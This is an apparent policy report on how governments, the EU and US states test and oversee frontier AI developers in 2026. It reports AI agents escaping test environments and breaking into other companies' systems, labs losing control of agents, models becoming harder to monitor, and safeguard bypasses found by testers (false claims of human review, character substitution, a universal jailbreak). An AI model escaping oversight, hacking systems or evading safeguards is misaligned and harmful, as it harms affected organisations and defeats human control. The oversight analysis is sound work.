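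Google and Meta previously allowed METR to examine their internal models for the Frontier Risk Report, and xAI has given METR access and tokens for assessments. These are smaller commitments than having evaluators work inside the company. The companies in the Risk Report could withdraw without telling anyone, which would be much harder for Anthropic or OpenAI now that both have publicly named their evaluators.

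Transluce's six-week embedded programme runs into January 2027, and Apollo is unlikely to finish its four-month programme before March. METR's November report on Anthropic came from the older, separate project, so it is not a first result of the embedded programmes. METR tentatively plans to repeat its Frontier Risk Report in late 2026 and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose in future assessments.

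## Voluntary agreements with the US and UK governments

METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI at the companies' invitation, and the US and UK governments test frontier models on the same basis. The governments have classified intelligence and more money than any nonprofit, but none of their testing agreements lets them stop a model's release.

### How government testing began

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the Biden administration that they would test new models and share information about them. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented the promises as a step towards responsible AI, but Michigan Public (2023) reported that the administration had no exact plan for holding the companies to them. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, leading developers agreed that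 governments should help test models before and after release. The US and UK both set up institutes to do this testing.

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release, and would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding.

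Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the companies signed amid a growing push for regulation, including a controversial bill in California. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model predicts voluntary restraint in this situation, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the companies were trying to head off a law.

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. The order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results to the government. The two memoranda remained in effect, though either side could have ended them. The new administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and refocused it on national security.

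### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

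Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can assess its underlying capabilities. Experts from other government agencies may take part, and some of the testing can take place in classified environments. Access to a model may therefore extend beyond a few CAISI specialists, while the public may learn very little. NIST did not announce any power to delay a release or any requirement that companies fix the problems CAISI finds.

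Companies do fix some of the weaknesses that government testers find. In earlier work with Anthropic, CAISI found that users could get past the company's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then patched both weaknesses, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). These repairs were useful, but Anthropic had good reason to make them because they took little effort. A finding that called for a three-month delay would be a harder test of the arrangement.

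The programme also looked fragile from the start. Within a week the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, removed its announcement of the three new agreements from its website, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports. The link later led to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal, but The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* cautions that it does not necessarily mean the tests were cancelled.

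CAISI's access to models for testing depends on the goodwill of both the companies and the president. It has no permanent basis in law, so a commerce secretary could reorganise it without asking Congress. Its leadership has already been unstable. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the post of director four days after starting because White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute.

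### What the British institute could not check

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no statutory right to access a developer's model either. It publishes some of its findings, and its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 shows how much a government tester can learn with a developer's consent and what limits its access may have.

AISI judged GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI planned to sell the model to the public and rely on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on practically any request.

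OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked, and that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to AISI in any case.

The repair may well have been sound, and OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts. But a test of an earlier version is weak evidence about the version customers get. An agreement could solve this by giving the institute a few days with the finished safeguards before release, and the right to say publicly if it didn't get that access.

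### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 alarmed officials in Washington because the model seemed so good at finding software flaws. The White House drafted an order in response. Trump was due to sign it in front of technology executives on 21 May but cancelled, saying he didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a revised version without a ceremony on 2 June (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). An earlier draft had given the government 90 days with a model, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), but the final order gives it up to 30.

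The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure with four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and a threshold for concern.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, consults other officials and decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask about a model it is still building.
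3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, which can then use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

The order counts the 30 days in the third step back from an earlier date than public release, which is the date many press accounts give. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 September and to the public on 1 December, the government could have it from 2 August, 30 days before the banks and four months before the public. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered five would still be within the framework.

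The tests cover only hacking. A model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not count as covered, although CAISI could still examine it under its separate agreements.

The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models, as did the May draft, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Before the order, some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new medicines before anyone can sell them. EY's analysts think compulsory approval would probably need an act of Congress, except where the government sets conditions for companies that sell to it, which could matter a lot to a developer with federal contracts.

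The government cannot delay a release under its testing agreements, but it has used powers outside the order to keep models from customers. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by subjecting them to export controls, the laws that restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. It then worked with Anthropic on security before the models became available. A company deciding whether to volunteer a model for testing will take this into account. The subtitle of *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order a voluntary framework with mandatory implications.

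Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion set a "dangerous precedent". The order gives no public criteria for deciding what counts as a covered model or a trusted partner, so an administration could use either decision against a company it disliked. He gave Anthropic as an example.

### The unpublished framework

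Officials had 60 days to turn the order into a working framework. A White House official told Semafor that they finished on schedule by 1 August. They briefed companies at the White House on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details until then.

The White House told the companies what was in the framework but had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI labs were also unhappy. A company that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to hand over its most valuable product on terms it had not read. On 9 September, a coalition of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to release the text. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which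 campaigns for AI regulation in the public interest, published the letter.

There is a good case for keeping part of the framework secret. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to look harmless on them, and hostile states would learn which abilities worry American intelligence. Neither risk applies to publishing the procedure, including who may take part, how long the government keeps a model, who sees the results and how a company can contest a decision.

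The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, but secrecy also makes this impossible to check. The June order doesn't mention these models, and its timetable suits them badly because a developer that publishes weights for anyone to download may have no trusted partners to give access to first. Excluding them would omit the releases for which early testing matters most, since a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them.

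### The White House Accord

The summer's break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere put pressure on the companies to promise more. On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, although Microsoft lets CAISI test its models.

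Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes nearly all of the text. Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave in training and in use, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- **An internal team.** Staff check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
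- **An outsider.** An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The third layer requires less than it seems to. Either an evaluator who tests a model for two weeks or an auditor who spends a year examining the company would satisfy its wording. The outsider also checks the company's controls against the company's own intentions. If a developer intends its monitors to review one per cent of its agents' work, and they do, the auditor can truthfully say that the controls are operating as intended, even if one per cent is far too little.

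The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could eventually close these gaps, but they would be writing the standards for their own audits. The signatories also accept that it may one day make sense to turn the commitments into law.

The Accord isn't legally enforceable, and none of its four commitments includes a penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If OpenAI's agents broke into another company, OpenAI would have violated its promise about hacking. Its internal team would have to see to the repairs and its board committee would have to oversee them, but the Accord requires nothing else, and OpenAI wouldn't have to tell the government or the public.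 A court could still apply consumer law if the company had misled its customers.

OpenAI has tied its later conduct to the Accord most explicitly. It cited the Accord in November when it announced its four outside assessors, and it already had a board committee on safety and security that could serve as the fourth layer. Anthropic gave METR much wider access in October, but Amodei had promised this more than two weeks before he signed, so little of that change can be attributed to the Accord.

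Google, Meta and xAI had all let METR examine models before September. This shows some willingness to admit outsiders, but it doesn't show what the companies have changed since. Zuckerberg praised the Accord the next day as "a significant positive step", in a post reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but his support is not evidence of an audit. Nvidia's position is even less clear, because it makes most of its money from chips. The Accord does not require a company to name its auditor or publish a report, so the public couldn't tell whether any of these four companies was complying fully or doing nothing.

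| Arrangement | What outsiders examine | When | Who gets the results | Can the government delay release under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's 2024 memoranda | Abilities and safety risks of major new models | Before and after release | The company and the institute | No |
| CAISI's 2026 agreements | Mainly national security risks, often with safeguards off | Before and after release | The company and government experts; some work is classified | No |
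| UK AISI's tests | Hacking ability and safeguards, in the case of GPT-5.5 | Before release, though not on the final safeguards | The company and AISI, which publishes some findings | No |
| June order and August framework | Hacking ability | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The developer and federal agencies, under confidentiality terms | No |
| White House Accord | The company's own controls | No timetable | The company's board committee | No |

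### What governments gain by asking

Voluntary agreements can be made quickly. CAISI agreed new terms with five developers within about a month of the Mythos announcement. Meanwhile, members of Congress were still drafting a bill of more than 250 pages that would require audits, and EY's analysts thought a sweeping federal law unlikely in 2026. When models improve every few months, testing them under imperfect terms this summer may be more useful than testing them under better terms in two years.

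Governments also know things that private testers don't. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no company can replicate the federal government's classified intelligence, secure computers, or expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear defence. A nonprofit can check whether a model explains a known attack, but an intelligence officer may recognise that the model has found one that a foreign army is already using. OpenAI has an interest in making federal testing sound sufficient because it also has to deal with state governments, but the point about expertise is hard to dispute.

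The argument about cooperation is less certain. A company under a legal duty has a reason to hand over only what the law requires and have its lawyers contest the rest. Under the voluntary agreements, developers have supplied unreleased models with the safeguards off, which is about as much access as someone testing the models' abilities could ask for. Nobody knows whether they would have been less helpful under a statute. Since June 2026, a government they cooperate with has also been able to use export controls against them, so they may be helping partly out of fear.

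### What an agreement cannot secure

A government that relies on voluntary agreements learns what a model can do but has to persuade the company to act on the findings. Persuasion has worked for small fixes, but it is much less likely to work when a fix would let a competitor release first. Nuclear operators at Peach Bottom ignored their inspectors for years when less was at stake.

The public learns even less than the government does, so joining CAISI's programme is poor evidence that a developer is safe. Companies can still use it to look responsible. Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck told SecureWorld that taking part signals cooperation and also stimulates demand in a market driven by fear. Black Duck sells software security testing, so it stands to gain from that demand.

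The lack of a common standard especially weakens the Accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not define independence, establish who is qualified to assess a developer or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and a firm could help design a developer's controls and then certify them. On this reading, Accenture, which has a large joint business with Anthropic, could probably serve as Anthropic's independent evaluator.

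Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and EY also sells assurance services. Desai's description of the gap is right, as the one-page Accord shows. Her remedies deserve more suspicion, because accreditation and minimum qualifications would favour established firms like hers over a nonprofit such as METR, which has no background in financial auditing but knows far more about how models misbehave. Requiring assessors to disclose their business ties and the limits of their access would address much of the problem without giving Schellman an advantage.

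## The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can require a developer to withdraw an AI model from the European market. No American or British testing agreement gives a government this power. The Commission has had it since 2 August 2026 under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. By early December, it had sent developers many questions but had not announced any fines or withdrawals.

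### How the Act reaches a foreign developer

The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* sets out. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products.

A developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before selling in the EU. The representative keeps the model's documentation and answers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *Article 54* requires the representative to resign if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, and to tell the AI Office why. The representative could therefore alert the AI Office to violations, though the developer chooses it, pays it and largely controls what it sees. *Article 54* exempts open-source developers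 from appointing a representative unless their model presents systemic risk.

Under the Act, systemic risk is the danger that a very capable model could cause harm on a scale that affects the whole EU. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet this threshold, but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

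Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds four duties for a model with systemic risk:

- Evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses.
- Assess and reduce the systemic risks.
- Report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack.

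The risks to be assessed include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, so two models from the same company can be under different obligations.

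### What the Commission can demand

The Act gives the Commission four main powers over developers of general-purpose models.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand documents and anything else it needs to check compliance | It must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false answers |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
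| Request measures (Article 93) | Tell the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| Fine the developer (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to reply |

In the text published by the Commission, *Article 93* provides only for a "request" to withdraw a model, but under *Article 101* a developer can be fined just for ignoring the request. The developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

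The rules on evaluation are much stronger than anything METR or Apollo has obtained by contract. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) took effect on 10 August. It lets the Commission demand every level of access to a model that the developer's employees have, and more if the evaluation needs it. That can include the source code, the weights, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logs that would show what the testers were doing. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, had discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators.

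The Commission also has more control over what becomes public than embedded evaluators do, since their contracts usually leave that decision to the developer. A developer that wants something kept confidential must identify it and, if asked, justify the claim document by document. If the Commission disagrees, or decides that a greater public interest requires disclosure, it gives the developer a week to object and can then publish anyway. The public may still see little, because the Commission must protect genuine trade secrets and has no general duty to publish its evaluations.

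When it appoints outside experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had a contract with any AI developer in at least the previous twelve months. This would rightly count against Accenture's Faculty, but it would also count against METR, Apollo and Transluce, which have some of the most relevant experience. The rule does not automatically exclude them, so the Commission will have to choose between experts who know the companies well and experts with no ties to them.

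Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates an AI system that a company has built on its own model. ChatGPT is one such system. Its powers over models themselves, including those a company uses only internally, do not include such inspections.

The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if it makes a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act and sees an urgent risk of serious harm. In an ordinary case, the developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Commission has five years from the misconduct to impose a fine.

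### How large a fine could be

The Commission could fine a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion in the previous financial year up to €600 million, which is 3 per cent of that turnover, or about eleven days' sales. The €15 million limit matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because for them it is higher than 3 per cent of turnover. A company with sales of €50 million could be fined up to 30 per cent of its turnover.

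Basing the fine on the previous year's turnover favours companies that grow quickly. If this company's turnover tripled to €60 billion, the same €600 million fine would be less than four days' turnover by the time the company had to pay.

A maximum fine might therefore cost less than obeying the rules. The company sells about €1.7 billion a month. If it would lose more than about a third of those sales by delaying a model for a month to finish safety tests, it could save money by releasing the model on time and paying the fine. The threat of a withdrawal changes this calculation, because losing the European market would cost the company €4 billion a year if a fifth of its turnover came from there.

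### The Code of Practice and outside evaluation

Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides that detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding, so a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies.

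A signatory to the Code of Practice must write a safety framework specifying which risks it will accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days after a developer learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

The safety chapter also requires independent external evaluation. Besides its own tests, a signatory must have qualified outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk. They need expertise in that risk, technical skill and adequate security of their own. The Code makes two exceptions:

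1. **The model is similarly safe or safer.** A developer can skip outside evaluation for a given risk if the model is no more dangerous in that respect than one that has already been through the full assessment. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify.
2. **Nobody suitable is available.** A developer can go ahead without outsiders if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

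The similar-model exception avoids duplicated work, and a company's most capable new model should rarely qualify. But the developer makes the comparison, and it might overlook a danger that the older model did not have. The shortage exception could matter more. METR has money but struggles to hire, and a developer that offered unattractive terms might get no response from good evaluators. The AI Office would need to examine the terms offered as well as how long the developer searched.

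After release, signatories must also give outside researchers free access to the most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The same exception applies to similarly safe models. Testing a model could still miss a company's failure to act on warning signs, as OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face break-in.

The outsiders' reports go to the AI Office along with the developer's own, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, but the public gets at most a summary.

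### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. Anthropic said in July 2025 that the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. OpenAI presented its signature as part of a wider plan to invest in Europe. Mistral signed within days of its chief executive and other European business leaders asking the EU to postpone much of the Act.

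Google signed the Code but warned that it and the Act could slow AI development in Europe. It objected in particular to departures from existing copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would badly harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's copyright and transparency duties.

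Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", as quoted in Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The Commission's list still does not include Meta, and xAI's position has not changed. The list also omits the large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

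Kaplan's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis. Article 55 requires a developer to test its model by attacking it but doesn't require outsiders to do the testing. The Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing". ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, nevertheless told Portuguese reporters in November 2026 that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts. A signatory has accepted that duty, subject to the two exceptions. Meta could argue that a rigorous internal test is enough, and a court might have to decide.

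### What signing saves and what it costs

The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would have by proving compliance in other ways. It can check signatories against the Code, whereas other companies have to explain why their methods are as good and should expect more questions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories also benefit from greater trust because they are open about their measures. If the Commission later fines a company, it must take the company's commitments under the Code into account.

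These advantages don't give signatories immunity. Under the Act, only formal European standards create a legal presumption that a company complies. Signing the Code makes compliance easier to show and gives the regulator a detailed list of promises to check.

Cooperation seems to have spared some companies formal requests from the Commission. When the first requests went out in August 2026, Virkkunen said that some developers had not received one because her officials had already been in close contact with them. This helps companies that talk to the regulator early, whether or not they have signed the code, but signing alone may not be enough. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, in March 2026, an AI Office official complained that larger developers were hesitant to share information, including the training-data summary that the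 Act requires.

Events in the autumn suggest that signing the Code of Practice gives developers little protection once something has gone wrong. Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel in October that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all had incidents in which they lost control of AI agents. The follow-up questions went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed, probably because their incidents were the most widely reported. There is still no public evidence that refusing to sign has hurt Meta.

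The burdens of signing the Code are mostly staff time, evaluators' fees and the risk of having to disclose something valuable. A company that doesn't sign must still do much of the same work, because Article 55 binds it too. For a developer like Anthropic, which already published risk reports and gave METR access, the additional burden was probably small. It would be larger for a company that doesn't regularly use outside evaluators.

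### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was headed "Simple request for information" but was less simple than the heading suggests. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU, so it has seen the process from their side.

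According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission sent one set of requests to developers of some of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. A developer that ignored the request would get a second one and then risk a fine.

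The other set concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that some of the August requests went to Chinese companies.

The Commission took a harder tone in September after more reports of misbehaving AI agents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Without them, it would have nowhere safe to examine the model weights it has a legal right to obtain.

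By 9 November every company had answered the August requests. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-ins. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there were, which happened in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies changed afterwards. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

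Virkkunen said the two companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Developers can only report incidents they have noticed, and fines for misleading answers cannot change that.

Uuk reports that researchers and campaigners, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, made a similar point in an open letter to EU leaders in November, objecting that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up with evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary.

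In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The article also predicted that proceedings would increase tension with the United States, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

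### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have a good defence, because their models broke into other companies' systems during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers think the exemption puts the summer's incidents outside the Commission's powers.

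A Commission official said that the Act does not apply during testing but applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which quotes the official, calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court cases under the Act.

The official's argument makes practical sense, since an attack does the same damage to a European company whether or not the model behind it was on sale. But the exemption depends on whether the developer has placed the model on the market, and an escaped model doesn't clearly meet that condition. The problem is greatest for the OpenAI research prototype that took part in the Hugging Face attack, because the company never meant to release it. In September the Commission declined to say which versions of the models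 were available in the EU.

Bloomberg's sources offered a different argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument would be strongest for a model already on sale, since its developer has a continuing duty to assess and reduce its risks. It may also help that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, under which developers assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act. If the companies won on this point, the Commission would have to wait for a dangerous model to go on sale, or ask the EU's legislators to change the law.

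### Products that came late to Europe or not at all

A developer that dislikes these rules can release its products elsewhere first, or leave Europe out entirely. Several companies did so before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied:

| Company and product | What happened in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, about four months after its first release | Questions from Ireland's data protection regulator |
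| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after its American release | Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Meta's licences from 2024 withheld them from people and companies based in the EU | Mainly uncertainty over using Europeans' data for training |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Arrived in February 2025, more than two months after its American release | OpenAI gave no detailed legal reason |

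These cases show that European rules can delay Europeans' access to a product. They provide much less evidence about the AI Act, because the known disputes were over privacy or competition. The delays by Google, Apple and OpenAI also ended within months, which suggests that the companies thought the European market was worth the trouble.

Meta's licence shows how a developer can use a usage limit to avoid a regulator's jurisdiction. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for sale there, the second company takes on the provider's duties. A small European firm could then be responsible for documenting a model it did not train.

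The Act is also meant to cause some delay, such as when a developer holds a model back to finish assessing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The case for delay is less clear when a model is good at finding software flaws, because a hospital in Lyon might have to wait for a tool that could repair its systems while hackers elsewhere already had access to it.

Commission officials have responded to these complaints. When Apple announced its delay in 2024, Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said the delay amounted to an admission that Apple was restricting competition. On the AI Act, Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* quotes Virkkunen as arguing that clear rules give innovators legal certainty. When European companies asked for a pause in July 2025, Regnier said there would be none.

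A year later, the EU postponed part of the Act, giving industry a delay that the Commission had ruled out. It moved the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and gave products that contain high-risk AI until August 2028. It left the duties of frontier developers in place.

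## State audit laws and legal action over AI incidents

The United States has no national counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so its first binding rules for frontier developers came from the states. California and New York require large developers to publish their safety plans, and Illinois will also require outside audits. But after OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems in summer 2026, California's attorney general turned to much older laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices.

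### Safety plans that California can enforce

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

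SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company uses outsiders to assess those risks, but it doesn't require an audit. If a company ignored its framework, the state would probably learn of it only from an employee or a news report.

A law that holds a company to its own commitments gives it a reason to commit to less. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the list of criticisms that thezvi reprinted, Nathan Calvin complained that the framework was weaker than the policy and had no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

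SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report the incident as a loss of control.

California's SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

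The companies were friendlier to SB 53, which left out the audits. Anthropic endorsed it, and Meta called it a positive step after Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

### Auditors without a compulsory audit

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about auditors of AI companies. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, called it the first law of its kind in the country. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly allows developers to operate in California without hiring one of these organisations.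 A developer that wants an audit chooses the auditor and pays it at market rates, and the payment can't depend on the result.

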